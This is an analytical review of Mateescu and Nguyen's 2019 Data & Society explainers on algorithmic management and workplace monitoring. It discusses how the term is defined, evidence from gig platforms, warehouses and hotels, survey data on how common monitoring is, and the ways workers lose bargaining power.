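# Mateescu and Nguyen's 2019 Explainers on Algorithmic Management and Workplace Surveillance

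## The two explainers and their definition of algorithmic management

Algorithmic management is the use of data and software to direct, schedule, evaluate or discipline workers, with the software making some or all of the decisions. For example, Uber's app picks a driver's next passenger and sets the fare, and in a shop, software may draw up the weekly rota instead of a supervisor. In February 2019 Data & Society, an American research institute that studies the social effects of data-driven technology, published two short introductory guides, or "explainers", by Alexandra Mateescu and Aiha Nguyen, one on algorithmic management and one on the workplace monitoring that supplies its data.

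Mateescu was a researcher at the institute and had earlier illustrated its paper on Uber and Lyft drivers, Rosenblat and Hwang's *Regional Diversity in Autonomy and Work* (2016). Nguyen was its labour engagement lead. One explainer, *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace*, defines the practice and describes its effects on workers' rights. Their companion explainer, *Workplace Monitoring & Surveillance* (2019), covers the collection of data about workers and sorts it into four trends. The last is "gamification and algorithmic management", so the two subjects overlap. The institute had covered monitoring before, in Rosenblat, Kneese and boyd's *Workplace Surveillance* (2014), which described it as "an age-old practice".

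Neither explainer reports a new study. Mateescu and Nguyen call the first "a basic introductory overview" and outline other people's research, so readers who want to know how well a claim is supported have to consult the studies behind it. For the central concept, algorithmic management, those are two studies of ride-hailing drivers.

### Where the term came from

Lee, Kusbit and colleagues coined the term "algorithmic management" in *Working with Machines* (2015), a study of Uber and Lyft. Both are gig platforms, companies that assign short paid tasks through an app, usually to people they treat as independent contractors. The researchers interviewed 21 drivers and 12 passengers, and read drivers' forums and company communications. They defined algorithmic management as "software algorithms that assume managerial functions" and the "surrounding institutional devices" that support the software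 in practice.

Later definitions tend to omit the second half of this one, which is unfortunate because much of the pressure on drivers came from company rules that involved little calculation. A driver's acceptance rate was simply rides accepted divided by requests sent. It mattered because drivers with low rates or low passenger scores could lose access to the app.

Lee and colleagues matched parts of the app to the jobs of a human manager. The app assigned work by offering a ride to a driver, who had 15 seconds to accept it. It gave drivers information through a map coloured to show where fares were surging. It evaluated them by their acceptance rate and by a consumer-sourced rating, a score that customers give and the company uses to judge the worker. This let a few managers in each city oversee hundreds or thousands of drivers. Drivers who averaged below 4.7 stars out of five described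 frustration and fear of losing the work.

Rosenblat and Stark (2016), in *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries*, adopted the term and used it to examine power. Rosenblat worked at Data & Society, which published the explainers. Over nine months, the pair collected about 1,350 items from Uber drivers' forums and interviewed seven drivers. They warn that drivers who post on such forums may hold stronger opinions than other drivers.

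Their main concept is information asymmetry, where the employer knows far more than the worker about the work, the pay or the rules. Uber drivers had to accept a ride before they saw its destination or fare. In Savannah, Georgia, the minimum fare in September 2015 was $5. Uber took a $1 fee and then at least 20% of the remaining $4, so a driver could accept a ride and then find that it paid $3.20 before expenses. Delivery workers have faced a similar problem. Tech Brew (2020) reported that workers for Shipt were campaigning for the return of an older commission-based pay model, which had let them easily check their paychecks.

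Rosenblat and Stark also describe nudges, which are prompts or incentives that steer a worker's choice without ordering it. A driver who tried to log off might get the message "Are you sure you want to go offline?", with a note that demand was very high nearby. This is advertising if drivers are customers of a software company, as Uber maintained, but it looks much more like an instruction if Uber is their employer. Which it is depends partly on worker classification, the legal question of whether someone is an employee, with the protections that follow, or an independent contractor. Drivers in California were already suing Uber over their classification.

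Mateescu and Nguyen write that gig companies call their workers contractors while using technology to control them, which is the drivers' complaint in this dispute. They also write that the technology makes the contractor label easier to apply, because the company isn't "directly" managing anyone. Both claims can be true, since a driver's lawyer can point to the app as proof of control while the company's lawyer points to the lack of a boss.

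### Two wordings of one definition

In the executive summary, Mateescu and Nguyen define algorithmic management as "a diverse set of technological tools and techniques to remotely manage workforces". The tools rely on data collection and surveillance to enable "automated or semi-automated decision-making". The institute's web page for the explainer describes them slightly differently, as tools that "structure the conditions of work and remotely manage workforces" and enable automated decisions in real time, and it omits the word "semi-automated".

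The added phrase, "structure the conditions of work," extends the definition beyond "remotely manage," which suggests someone giving directions from a distance. Much of what Rosenblat and Stark found involved no directions. Nobody told the Savannah driver to take the $3.20 trip, but the app's designers had left the fare off the screen, and the added phrase covers that kind of decision. It also suits the example on the same web page, an algorithm that assigns shifts to restaurant servers, whose manager may well be in the same room.

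The phrase about structuring the conditions of work excludes very little by itself, because almost any business software does that, including a till. The definition also joins its two halves with "and", so on a literal reading a tool has to do both, which would make the longer version the narrower one. Given the servers, Mateescu and Nguyen presumably meant to widen the definition.

### The five typical features

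Mateescu and Nguyen add a list of five features that such systems "typically include". The P2P Foundation's wiki page *Algorithmic Management in the Workplace* reproduces the list and the sector examples.

The first item on the list is "prolific data collection and surveillance of workers through technology." The clearest example is domestic workers and hotel housekeepers, whom employers increasingly track and manage remotely through software. They do much of their work out of a supervisor's sight, so the software often monitors work that nobody watched before.

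The next feature is real-time responsiveness, which means that management decisions follow the data as it arrives. Uber's surge map is an extreme case, as drivers told Lee and colleagues that surge areas could switch on and off by the second. The explainer's examples from conventional employment are less extreme. UPS, Amazon and grocery chains use automated systems to optimise delivery workers' daily routes, which counts as real-time management only if the route can change while the van is out.

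Route planning better illustrates the third feature, automated or semi-automated decision-making. So does scheduling in retail and service work, where Mateescu and Nguyen see software replacing managers' discretion over who works when.

The fourth feature is the use of ratings or other metrics to evaluate performance. In shops and service businesses, customer ratings are replacing supervisors' evaluations. The drivers in Lee and colleagues' study thought ratings were a poor substitute. They believed passengers marked them down for traffic jams, GPS errors and surge prices. They also suspected that passengers rated them as harshly as they would a restaurant, although most of the passengers interviewed said they were more lenient with drivers than with other things they reviewed.

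The last part of the definition is the use of nudges and penalties to influence behaviour indirectly. Uber's hourly pay guarantees are an example. To qualify, a driver typically had to accept 90% of requests, complete a trip every hour and stay online for at least 50 minutes of each hour. Rosenblat and Stark point out that this amounts to scheduling a shift, though the driver has formally opted in.

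Mateescu and Nguyen credit gig companies with developing many of these characteristics and describe the practice as becoming more common elsewhere. That order is plausible for ratings and nudges but probably wrong for routing and scheduling. When Lee and colleagues introduced the term in 2015, they opened with a list of workers whom algorithms already managed, including UPS delivery drivers, warehouse workers and Starbucks baristas.

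### Hard cases

Calling the features typical leaves open whether a system could lack one of them, or four, and still count. Some borderline cases help here.

In a policy paper for the British conciliation service Acas, Patrick Briône gives the example of a very simple workplace algorithm that records when each employee first logs on in the morning. The explainer's definition requires that the data enable decisions, so if nobody ever acts on the record, the program is only monitoring. But a firm that keeps a year of log-on times can decide next year to consult them when it chooses whom to dismiss, and the same program then becomes part of algorithmic management. Parent-Rocheleau and Parker (2021), in *Algorithms as work designers*, count monitoring itself as one of six management functions that algorithms can perform. This includes the program from the start, whether or not anyone uses the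 data, but it removes the boundary between the subjects of the two explainers.

A program that proposes next week's shifts but needs a store manager's approval fits the executive summary's definition, which includes the word "semi-automated", but probably not the web page's. The summary's wording is better, because approval can be anything from a real decision to a formality. Atkinson and Collins (2024), in *Algorithmic Management and a New Generation of Rights at Work*, describe Amazon warehouses where the manager's role is to carry out what the algorithm recommends. At Uber, they write, a human team can decide to deactivate a driver the software has flagged, but its decision is little more than a "symbolic act". If human approval were enough to exclude a system from the definition, any firm could avoid it by paying someone to approve whatever the software proposed.

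A fixed rota that a manager types into a spreadsheet falls outside the definition. The spreadsheet is a technological tool and it structures the conditions of work, but it uses no data about how anyone works and automates no decisions. If the manager adds a formula that gives the best Saturday shifts to whoever sold the most last month, the spreadsheet meets the definition, which does not depend on how sophisticated the technology is.

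A system doesn't need every feature Mateescu and Nguyen list to count as algorithmic management. A route planner has no customer ratings. An automatic rota needs no nudges, and if it comes out once a week it isn't responding in real time. That leaves data collection and decision-making, the two features that also appear in the definition itself, and even data collection about workers may not be required. Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues noted in *Algorithmic management in a work context* (2021) that retail scheduling systems draw on customer demand, seasonal patterns and past sales. A rota built entirely on such figures involves no surveillance of workers, yet Mateescu and Nguyen plainly regard automated scheduling as algorithmic management. Read strictly, their definition can exclude one of their main examples. Their examples do all involve software that takes over, wholly or partly, something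 a manager used to do.

### Rival definitions

Jarrahi and colleagues start from roughly this point, defining algorithmic management as "the delegation of managerial functions to algorithms". Lee, who had coined the term with her co-authors, was one of the writers. Their definition doesn't require surveillance or distance, so it covers the rota built on sales figures. It also implies that somebody does the delegating. Jarrahi and colleagues insist that algorithms have no purposes of their own, and that organisations choose where to install them and whether to follow their recommendations. The explainer's definition, a set of tools and techniques, leaves out whoever delegates, but it includes data about workers, which the shorter definition does not.

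*Algorithms workers can't see are increasingly pulling the management strings*, an article from the University of Western Australia, uses a narrower definition, applying the term to self-learning algorithms with responsibility to "make and execute decisions affecting workers". This excludes the manager-approved schedule. It would also exclude Uber's acceptance rate, which is a fraction and involves no self-learning. A definition that drops part of what the term was coined to describe seems of little use.

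The approval case is the most common one. Wood (2021) distinguished three levels in *Algorithmic Management*, written for the European Commission. Under "conditional" algorithmic management, human managers step in when the system asks them to. A "high" system runs without needing them, and under a "full" one they cannot intervene. Wood (2024) reviewed the research in *Algorithmic Management: From Technology to Politics and Theory* and found that most known examples are conditional, with ride-hailing a rare case of the "high" level. In a representative survey of Spain and Germany, the most common use was scheduling, and scheduling tools tend to depend on a manager's input.

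Researchers formed the concept by studying Uber and Lyft, which are unusually automated, and then applied it to workplaces where a supervisor still reads the software's output and raises problems with workers. Mateescu and Nguyen's definition remains usable in those workplaces because it includes the word "semi-automated". Their remark that scheduling software is "replacing managers' discretion" fits less well, at least as a general description. However, Wood notes that most of the empirical research outside gig platforms concerns warehouses, so nobody can say with much confidence how supervisors in shops, hotels or restaurants use these tools.

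### A new form of control, or Taylor's

In the early 1900s the American engineer Frederick Taylor argued that managers should time and study each task, decide the best way to do it, and plan the work themselves instead of leaving that to workers. He called this scientific management. Scholars disagree about whether algorithmic management continues it or is something new.

One Uber and Lyft driver in Lee and colleagues' study also drove a Yellow Cab. The taxi dispatch system showed him every incoming request, and he had learned which areas produced airport trips on Thursdays around four. The Uber and Lyft apps sent him requests without letting him choose among them, and he felt that algorithms now made decisions he used to make himself. Planning had moved from the worker to management, much as Taylor wanted. Rosenblat and Stark trace Uber's business model to "Taylorist traditions" of monitoring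 workers to find efficiencies, and Jarrahi and colleagues see the same spirit in algorithmic management generally.

The argument that algorithmic management is new rests on who does the managing. Taylor's system needed many supervisors, whereas Uber had no foreman. Rosenblat and Stark describe Uber's passengers acting as middle managers, whose ratings decide whether a driver keeps working. Wu (2026), in *The New Architecture of Control*, goes further and treats the shift of managerial authority from human supervisors to algorithms as the defining feature of platform labour markets. Moore and Joyce, in *Black box or hidden abode?*, also write of a new form of managerialism, although they analyse it with labour process theory, a Marxian approach that long predates the platforms.

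Evidence from food delivery complicates the claim that the software makes the difference. Griesbach, Reich and colleagues interviewed 55 workers and surveyed 955 for *Algorithmic Control in Platform Food Delivery Work*. All the platforms used algorithms to assign and evaluate work, but they differed considerably in how much they restricted workers' freedom. Instacart, the largest grocery delivery platform, was so strict that the researchers described its control as "algorithmic despotism". If platforms with broadly similar tools control people to such different degrees, much of the explanation must lie in how each company chooses to use those tools.

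Calling algorithmic management a new regime may also overstate the software's power. Woodcock makes this objection, arguing that we know platforms use these techniques but know much less about how well they work or how workers contest them. Lee and colleagues' interviews partly support this. More than half of the drivers said that surge prices did not influence them. One driver switched the app off and on at traffic lights to avoid distant requests. Others stayed online to earn an hourly bonus but parked among rival cars so that they would get no requests.

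On balance, the aims look like Taylor's, but using customers as supervisors at that scale, with so few managers, looks new. These studies can't settle whether workers are under tighter control than before, because they hardly compare the apps with what came earlier. Lee and colleagues came closest to making that comparison, with four drivers who had also worked in taxis, trucks or chauffeured cars. Wood similarly complains that research on algorithmic despotism needs more history to identify what is "truly novel".

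### Who took up the definition

Others reused the explainer's wording despite its imprecision, especially in Britain. Briône quotes the definition and all five features. His paper carries a disclaimer that the views are his own and that it is not Acas guidance, though it can be mistaken for Acas's position. The labour-law scholar Jeremias Adams-Prassl chose the explainer for an online collection at the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), and IFOW's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* repeats the definition and the sector examples.

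Atkinson and Collins, who are also labour lawyers, adopt the definition on the first page of their proposals for new rights at work. They keep the word "remotely", although one of their main cases is the Amazon warehouse, where handheld devices direct people who work in the same building as their managers. In *Artificial Intelligence and work*, Deranty and Corbin (2022) describe algorithmic management in their own terms, as tasks that human managers traditionally performed, but use Mateescu and Nguyen's four areas of concern to organise their review of its dangers.

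European Union bodies have mostly described algorithmic management in terms of managerial functions. *Platform work* (2025), by Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, describes algorithms carrying out a large part of these functions on platforms, and increasingly in logistics and warehousing. This is much closer to Jarrahi and colleagues' definition than to the explainer's.

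## The four kinds of workplace monitoring they describe

Algorithmic management usually needs data about workers, and the second explainer, *Workplace Monitoring & Surveillance* (Mateescu and Nguyen, 2019), covers how employers get it. It describes four trends: software that predicts workers' behaviour or flags suspected rule-breaking, the collection of biometric and health data, the tracking of working time and of people who work out of sight, and game-like competition and automated management.

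They accept that some monitoring is legitimate. In LSE Business Review, a London School of Economics blog, Nguyen accepts that employers may monitor people to protect assets and trade secrets, control costs, enforce protocols, make work more efficient or guard against legal liability. She argues that the same technology can serve "both beneficial and extractive ends", but gives no test for telling them apart. A camera over a till may deter robbers and also show a manager how long the cashier chats between customers. Which ends the technology serves therefore depends a lot on what the employer infers from the data and does next.

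### Prediction and flagging

A shop's till system logs each transaction along with the cashier who handled it. Exception-based reporting is software that searches this log for unusual patterns and identifies the workers behind them. Nguyen's example is a cashier who processes more customer returns than average and is suspected of faking some of them to pocket the refunds.

The number of returns a cashier processes is an easily measured proxy for dishonesty, which is hard to measure. It also depends on where the cashier works. Whoever staffs the returns counter in January will process more refunds than anyone else in the shop, however honest they are. Comparing that cashier only with others at the same counter would solve this problem, if the system records who worked there.

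A harder problem is that most cashiers don't steal, so the software can flag more honest cashiers than dishonest ones. Suppose a chain has 1,000 cashiers, 10 of whom make fake refunds, and the software flags 8 of those 10 and 5% of the honest ones. It would flag about 58 people, roughly 50 of whom did nothing wrong.

This does little harm if a manager looks into each flag before acting on it. In *Using Exception-Based Reporting to Reduce Noise in Retail Ops*, a page published by a software vendor, Shulman gives the example of an employee who takes 40% off a $150 purchase. Shulman concedes that it "could be nothing" and describes someone checking video footage to find out. But Cracked Labs' *Data at Work* describes fraud-prevention systems that continuously assess cashiers and put "high risk" ones on a "watch list". Suspicion then falls on the cashier instead of the transaction, and explaining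 one odd refund may not remove it.

Predictim, an online service for vetting babysitters and other domestic workers, made much weaker inferences. It scanned a candidate's social media posts and gave the prospective employer a personality profile with traits such as "bad attitude". A reporter tried it on their own children's caregivers for Gizmodo's *Predictim Claims Its AI Can Flag ‘Risky’ Babysitters*. The chief executive, Sal Parsa, told the reporter that the company had removed sex, gender and race from its training data and continuously audited its model.

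Slang varies between groups, so a model can score one group's writing lower even when race is removed from the data. Even an unbiased profile would need evidence that rude posts predict poor childcare. Unlike a flagged refund, a "bad attitude" score doesn't correspond to an event that someone can look up, and a babysitter who loses the job because of it never gets the chance to prove it wrong.

### Biometric and health data

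Fitness trackers count steps and estimate measures such as heart rate and sleep. BP America gave Fitbits to some of its employees, hoping to improve their health habits and persuade insurers to charge the company less. Rosenblat and colleagues reported in 2014 that the insurers did lower their rates, which saved BP a significant amount. Employees typically keep the devices on after work, so a workplace programme can also collect data about their evenings and weekends.

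Such programmes are usually voluntary, but refusing can be expensive. Rosenblat and colleagues describe a lawsuit against the pharmacy chain CVS over a health screening that allegedly asked employees about their weight and sexual activity. Those who refused paid $600 more a year to stay on the company's health plan. For someone on the US federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, that is about 83 hours' pay before tax. The choice would be no freer if an employer presented the same $600 as a discount for taking part.

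Rosenblat and colleagues point out that an employer who sponsors a programme doesn't necessarily see the data. If BP received only totals, a manager couldn't hold a particular employee's poor sleep against them. This protects participants more than it protects people who refuse. An employer that rewards participation has to know who took part, so employees who decline may look like worse risks simply for declining.

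Consent is a harder question with fingerprint time clocks, because hourly workers have to clock in. The clocks check who is starting a shift, which stops workers from clocking in for absent colleagues. Employers have a fair reason to want that, but a worker can't change a stolen fingerprint the way they could change a stolen PIN. By the time of Nguyen's article, more than 50 American companies had faced lawsuits over these clocks.

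Equitable Growth's *Workplace surveillance is becoming the new normal for U.S. workers* reports that Amazon put AI cameras in delivery vans and required drivers to sign forms consenting to the use of their biometric data if they wanted to keep working. A signature on those terms shows little more than that the driver knew about the cameras. The Human Technology Institute (2026) found that monitoring tools on sale in Australia include wearable neurotechnology, with which employers can collect even more intimate data.

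### Remote monitoring and time-tracking

Upwork, a platform for hiring freelancers, can record their keystrokes and mouse clicks and take screenshots to show clients how long they worked. Mateescu and Nguyen warn that work these records don't capture, such as group brainstorming or long-term planning, may go unpaid.

In a hypothetical example, a freelance writer charges $30 an hour, and the client pays only for time when the software registers activity.

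| Activity | Hours worked | Hours recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and editing on the computer | 5 | 5 |
| Phone call with the client's team | 1.5 | 0 |
| Planning the next article on paper | 1 | 0 |
| Reading a printed brief | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 5 |

The writer has done $240 worth of work but earns $150, or $18.75 an hour. The client might well agree to pay for the phone call, but the writer has to ask, and there is no record of the planning. To record eight hours at the same ratio, the writer would have to work 12.8 hours.

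Some employees face a version of this. "It's Always a Losing Game" (Sum, Shi and Fox, 2024), a study based on Reddit posts and interviews with workers, found cases where the timer paused when workers seemed inactive, which lengthened their working day. It also reports screenshots combined with a rule that workers be 85% productive, which would leave 72 minutes of an eight-hour day for everything the software doesn't count, including thinking. People who post about monitoring on Reddit are probably unhappier with it than most, so the study is better evidence that these practices occur than of how common they are.

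A client who has never met a freelancer needs some reason to trust the invoice, and a record of the work can help the worker too, but it matters a good deal who keeps the record and who can change it. Data & Society's *Beyond Disruption*, on domestic work and ride-hailing, found that workers often take screenshots or run their own time-tracking apps to have evidence in disputes.

Time records can also facilitate wage theft, an employer's failure to pay wages it owes. Employers can do this without advanced technology, by deleting minutes from a time card or having people work after they clock out. Rosenblat and colleagues note that Wal-Mart had been held liable for millions of dollars in wage theft. A subtler method is possible when a system logs each task separately, because the employer can decide that the gaps between tasks aren't work and stop paying for them. A hypothetical 12 unpaid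 minutes a day would add up to 50 hours over 250 working days, or $750 at $15 an hour.

The Nation's *The Inequalities of Workplace Surveillance* reports that workers at Kroger and American Airlines sued in 2018, alleging that their employers used time-tracking technology to subtract from their hourly wages. Whether such deductions are theft depends on whether the law counts those minutes as working time. Wage law often doesn't apply to independent contractors, so a deduction that would be illegal for an employee might just be a term of a contractor's agreement.

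### Gamification and algorithmic management

Gamification adds features of games, such as points, prizes and leaderboards, to work. The employer collects data on each person's pace, compares it with a target or with colleagues' pace, and displays the result. Competition at work is old; Rosenblat and colleagues mention managers in Frederick Taylor's day who turned stopwatch timing into a friendly contest. With continuous data collection, the contest can continue indefinitely, and the employer can change the target while people are working towards it.

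Cracked Labs describes a hotel system that sends room attendants to their next room with a target cleaning time and a timer running on their device. Suppose the target is 30 minutes and an attendant regularly finishes in 25. If the hotel then lowers the target to 25, working fast has made the attendant's job harder, and colleagues have a reason to slow down. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The workers Sum and colleagues studied also complained of rising targets. Leaderboards have a different problem, because half the staff will rank in the bottom half however hard everyone works.

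Workers also have an incentive to improve whatever is measured, even at the expense of the work itself. The security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted the explainer's summary in *On Surveillance in the Workplace* (2019), and a reader replied that programmers judged by lines of code would spread their code over more lines. Similarly, hotel cleaners who are timed will probably clean some rooms badly.

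### Do the four groups hold together?

Mateescu and Nguyen's groups overlap because they don't share a single basis. "Biometric and health data" is a kind of information, "remote monitoring" is a way of collecting it, and "prediction" and "algorithmic management" are things an employer does with it. A fingerprint time clock belongs in two of the groups, and so does the hotel's timer. This overlap is tolerable in an introductory guide to "trends", but nobody could use the list to measure how common each kind of monitoring is.

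Nguyen's own article for LSE has only three groups, leaving out gamification and algorithmic management, and discusses Uber's nudges under remote monitoring. This shorter list is tidier because it keeps data collection mostly separate from management. The explainers instead treat algorithmic management as a kind of monitoring, and monitoring as a part of algorithmic management. That can't be wholly right, because log-on records that nobody reads aren't used to manage anyone, and a rota can be built from sales figures without monitoring workers.

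None of the four groups clearly covers the use of customer data to manage workers, which Levy and Barocas (2018) found among retailers. A shop might track shoppers' movements and cut a worker's shift when few shoppers are likely to come in, even though it collected no data on the worker. In a later comment to the White House science office, Data & Society (2023) concluded that limiting the collection of workers' data won't end the harms of algorithmic management, which can also use customer reviews, weather and traffic. This is a good reason to treat algorithmic management and workplace surveillance as separate subjects.

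### What a European survey found

The explainer gives examples of monitoring but little idea of how common each kind is. The best later evidence comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. *Digital Monitoring, Algorithmic Management and the Platformisation of Work in Europe* (Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 70,316 working-age people in all 27 EU countries. Interviewers phoned randomly generated mobile numbers between October 2024 and January 2025, and the researchers weighted the answers to match each country's population. The main results are for employees.

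| Practice | Share of EU employees |
|---|---|
| Employer digitally records hours worked | 37% |
| Employer tracks entry, exit or movement, for example by swipe card | 36% |
| Automatic system allocates shifts or working time | 24% |
| Cameras monitor activities at work | 14% |
| Employer monitors internet use | 14% |
| Automatic system awards points, prizes or stars | 13% |
| Employer monitors calls or emails | 12% |
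| Automatic system ranks workers against colleagues | 12% |
| Employer monitors keystrokes, screen or documents | 11% |
| Employer monitors social media or public activity online | 7% |
| Digital device sets the pace of work | 5% |

By far the most common practices are modern versions of the time clock. Upwork-style monitoring of keystrokes and screens covers about one employee in nine, and about one in twenty works with devices that set the pace of work. The explainer's more alarming examples were real but not typical, at least in Europe. Rates vary widely by country and occupation, however. Cameras monitor 5% of employees in Germany and 50% in Romania, and 60% of lorry drivers have tracking systems in their vehicles.

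These figures may be too low, because people can only report monitoring they know about, and only about half said their employer had explicitly told them about it. The survey also provides little information about the explainer's first two trends, because it had no questions about health data or about whether software had flagged someone as a risk.

Monitoring may be heavier in the US. *Algorithmic Management Systems*, from the investor coalition ICCR, cites a 2022 New York Times investigation that found eight of the ten largest private employers in the US tracked individual workers' productivity. But this is a count of very large employers, so it can't be compared with a percentage of workers.

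Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues also classified monitoring, by looking statistically for practices that tend to occur together. They found three types, which track people's physical location, their computer activity and their time. They treat algorithmic management separately because they think a single broad category would group simple time-recording with intrusive surveillance. An OECD survey that used such a category found algorithmic management in 79% of firms in four European countries, a figure that is hard to interpret for that reason. Gonzalez Vazquez and colleagues' data support the separation. The number of monitoring practices a worker reports correlates at only about 0.25 with the number of algorithmic management practices, so either one explains about 6% of the variation in the other.

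Mateescu and Nguyen warn that monitoring can create "punitive work environments". In the survey, individual types of monitoring correlate only very weakly with stress and loss of autonomy. But among the roughly 2% of employees who face location tracking, computer monitoring, automated direction and automated evaluation all at once, stress is about a fifth of a standard deviation above average and autonomy about a quarter below. Office workers who combine computer monitoring with automated evaluation fare about as well as everyone else, or slightly better. These correlations don't show cause and effect, since heavily monitored jobs such as lorry driving may be stressful anyway. Still, they suggest that the harm depends on the job and the combination of monitoring, and listing the trends separately tends to obscure this.

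Schneier argued in 2019 that surveillance technologies reach people with diminished rights first, such as prisoners and children. A single survey can't establish that order, but it shows that monitoring is no longer confined to people with little power. Workers whose location is tracked tend to earn less, whereas computer monitoring is most common among clerks, fairly common among professionals and managers, and associated with slightly higher pay.

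### How workers respond

Workers have long found ways around monitoring. Rosenblat and colleagues describe call-centre staff who talked to an answering machine and recorded the conversation as a sale. The workers Sum and colleagues studied swapped complaints and advice with other workers and used technical tricks to appear active. Some had good reason to resist, because the software had wrongly flagged them.

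These tactics may help a worker in the short term, but they are risky. An employer that discovers a mouse-jiggling device is likely to treat it as dishonesty, even if the worker was using it to cover time spent thinking. The tactics also leave the rule in place for everyone else. If the employer bases targets on recorded activity, faking that activity can raise the next target.

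## How the explainers say workers lose power

In her LSE article, Nguyen argues that collecting data at work raises problems beyond individual privacy. The main one is power. Mateescu and Nguyen don't set out a formal argument, but across the two explainers it runs roughly like this:

1. Employers collect data about work that workers can't see.
2. Employers use the data to set workers' pace and pay, and to discipline them.
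3. Workers can't check or contest the results.
4. Bargaining power therefore moves from workers to employers.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that workers have little else to bargain with. Someone with two other job offers can leave an employer whose pay formula makes no sense, and a strong union can negotiate over software its members don't understand. The assumption is plausible for many gig workers but less so for workers such as unionised hotel staff.

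Mateescu and Nguyen sort the harms into four areas: surveillance and control, transparency, bias and discrimination, and accountability. Several of these overlap in how the grocery delivery platform Instacart treated tips.

### Instacart's tips

According to Portside, in 2018 Instacart began counting customers' tips towards workers' guaranteed base pay of $10, so customers sometimes paid almost all of the $10. The illustrative figures below assume that the guarantee applies to each order and that Instacart pays only what the tip doesn't cover.

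| Customer's tip | Instacart pays | Worker receives | Worker would receive if the tip were extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| $4 | $6 | $10 | $14 |
| $9 | $1 | $10 | $19 |
| $12 | $0 | $12 | $22 |

In effect, any tip up to $10 goes to Instacart. If 100 customers each tipped $4, they would pay $400 in total, but the workers would earn no more than they would have without tips.

Nguyen points out that companies can substitute tips for pay because they have detailed information about workers' earnings. The customer knows the tip but not what Instacart adds. A worker who sees only a $10 total can't tell a $9 tip from no tip. An itemised payslip would show the substitution on that worker's own orders, but only the company can see how tips and pay are related across all orders.

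Publicity had led Instacart to drop the policy by the time of Nguyen's article, although she wrote that DoorDash and Amazon Flex still did the same. So people can contest a rule like this once enough of them know about it. But knowing about a later change didn't help Instacart's workers much. The company cut the default tip in its app from 10% to 5%. More than a thousand workers walked out to demand the old default, and two days later, Portside reports, Instacart cut one of their bonuses.

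Tech Policy Press' *The Case for Regulating App-Based Work* describes a subtler version, "tip subsidization", in which an app lowers the base pay on orders with higher tips. With no fixed guarantee to compare against, a worker would have to record many orders to notice the pattern, and differences in distance and order size would obscure it.

### Nudges towards badly paid work

Detailed data also helps a company steer workers. Nguyen gives the examples of Uber and Handy, a platform for booking cleaners and other household help. Both companies collect data about jobs, messages and pay, and can use it to direct workers to poorly paid tasks that they might refuse if they knew more.

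Suppose Handy offers a cleaner $40 for a two-hour job without making clear that the journey takes an hour each way. The job appears to pay $20 an hour, but it pays $10 once travel time is included. The cleaner might have preferred a $36 job around the corner, but the company wants every booking filled.

Instacart used a cruder method. The Counter's *Is Instacart the worst of the food delivery apps?* recounts a Bloomberg report that the app pinged loudly for four minutes whenever a job came up. Workers usually had no button for declining a bad job, so they put up with the noise while they waited for a better one. The nudge concealed nothing from workers and, if it worked, did so by making refusal unpleasant.

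Nudges can be defended because workers are free to refuse them and some are good advice. A driver who hears that demand is high nearby may well earn more by going there. But only the company can check this, because only it knows what drivers earned after following such messages. There is good evidence that platforms nudge workers, but how much money workers lose by complying is mostly guesswork, and many of the drivers Lee and colleagues studied weren't swayed by surge prices.

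### Pace and discretion

Surveillance and control is the best documented of the four harms, at least in warehouses. Software that times every task lets an employer set a target for each one and notice every pause. When the software also chooses the next task, workers no longer decide how to organise their day.

In *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, Cheon and Erickson (2025) studied Amazon warehouses over two years. They followed three online communities of workers and interviewed 16 people from 16 warehouses in 12 US states. Each worker's scans determine a "rate", the number of items handled per hour. Workers said the standard rate for a newly hired picker was a bit over 200, or one item about every 18 seconds, and the expected rate in peak season was 420, or one about every 9 seconds. A gap of more than a few minutes between scans counts as "time off task", and one interviewee said that two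 hours of it meant instant dismissal. Another said that reaching 99.6% of the target still counted as underperforming.

Workers at different sites described much the same system, so there is little doubt that it exists, though the usual doubts about forum users apply and the researchers couldn't observe the warehouses directly. Workers also found ways around the system. One raised her rate without the walking by printing the barcodes for items and shelves and scanning them in one spot. Cheon and Erickson note that such tricks largely serve management's interest in high rates.

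Hotel housekeepers have lost control over the order and pace of their work. Elsa Roldan, who cleans rooms in Las Vegas, used to work her way down the corridor with a clipboard. In Proof News' *More Stress, Fewer Breaks*, she describes how an app called HotSOS sent her back and forth between floors, sometimes for 20 minutes at a time, to reach whichever room it ranked next. Luz Nuñez, who works at a resort near Palm Springs, has to earn 420 "credits" a day, each worth roughly a minute of cleaning. That adds up to about seven hours, not counting the extra time that filthy rooms take. She logs her breaks but works through them.

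A third housekeeper, Flores, found the app useful for seeing her assignments and asking for bedsheets. Three housekeepers are too few to show what is typical. Amadeus, which sells HotSOS, claims that it raises housekeepers' productivity by double digits, which is consistent with Nuñez's complaint that she has to work faster.

The same kind of software can leave workers much freer. Spektor, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Working Together*, interviewed 60 people, 37 of them room attendants, during a three-day visit to a unionised hotel on the US West Coast. The union contract lets attendants choose the order of their rooms. The app has no feature for this, so the hotel gives every room the same priority, and attendants tap "come back later" until they reach the one they want. The researchers heard of no case where managers used the app for discipline, though attendants complained about phones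 that died mid-shift and having to type with wet hands. This hotel welcomed the researchers, who worked with the hotel workers' union, and it is probably better than most, but it shows that the software needn't dictate the order of work.

The broadest evidence on how far these cases generalise across firms is a survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, published in 2025 and summarised in the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* The survey asked whether their firms used any of 15 kinds of software to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers.

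| Firms using at least one tool | To instruct | To monitor | To evaluate | Of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 90% | about 90% | about 90% | 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 69% | 67% | 35% | 79% |
| Japan | 25% | 32% | 11% | 40% |

The survey counts a firm as using algorithmic management if it has even one tool, so the figures for particular tools are more useful than the totals. Across the six countries, 14% of firms used software to sanction poor performance and 23% used it to reward good performance. Most firms in the survey had nothing as punitive as Amazon's system.

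### Checking and contesting the results

Mateescu and Nguyen argue that workers struggle to challenge a system when they can't find out how it works or lack the expertise to assess it. So publishing a formula might not be enough for them to challenge it.

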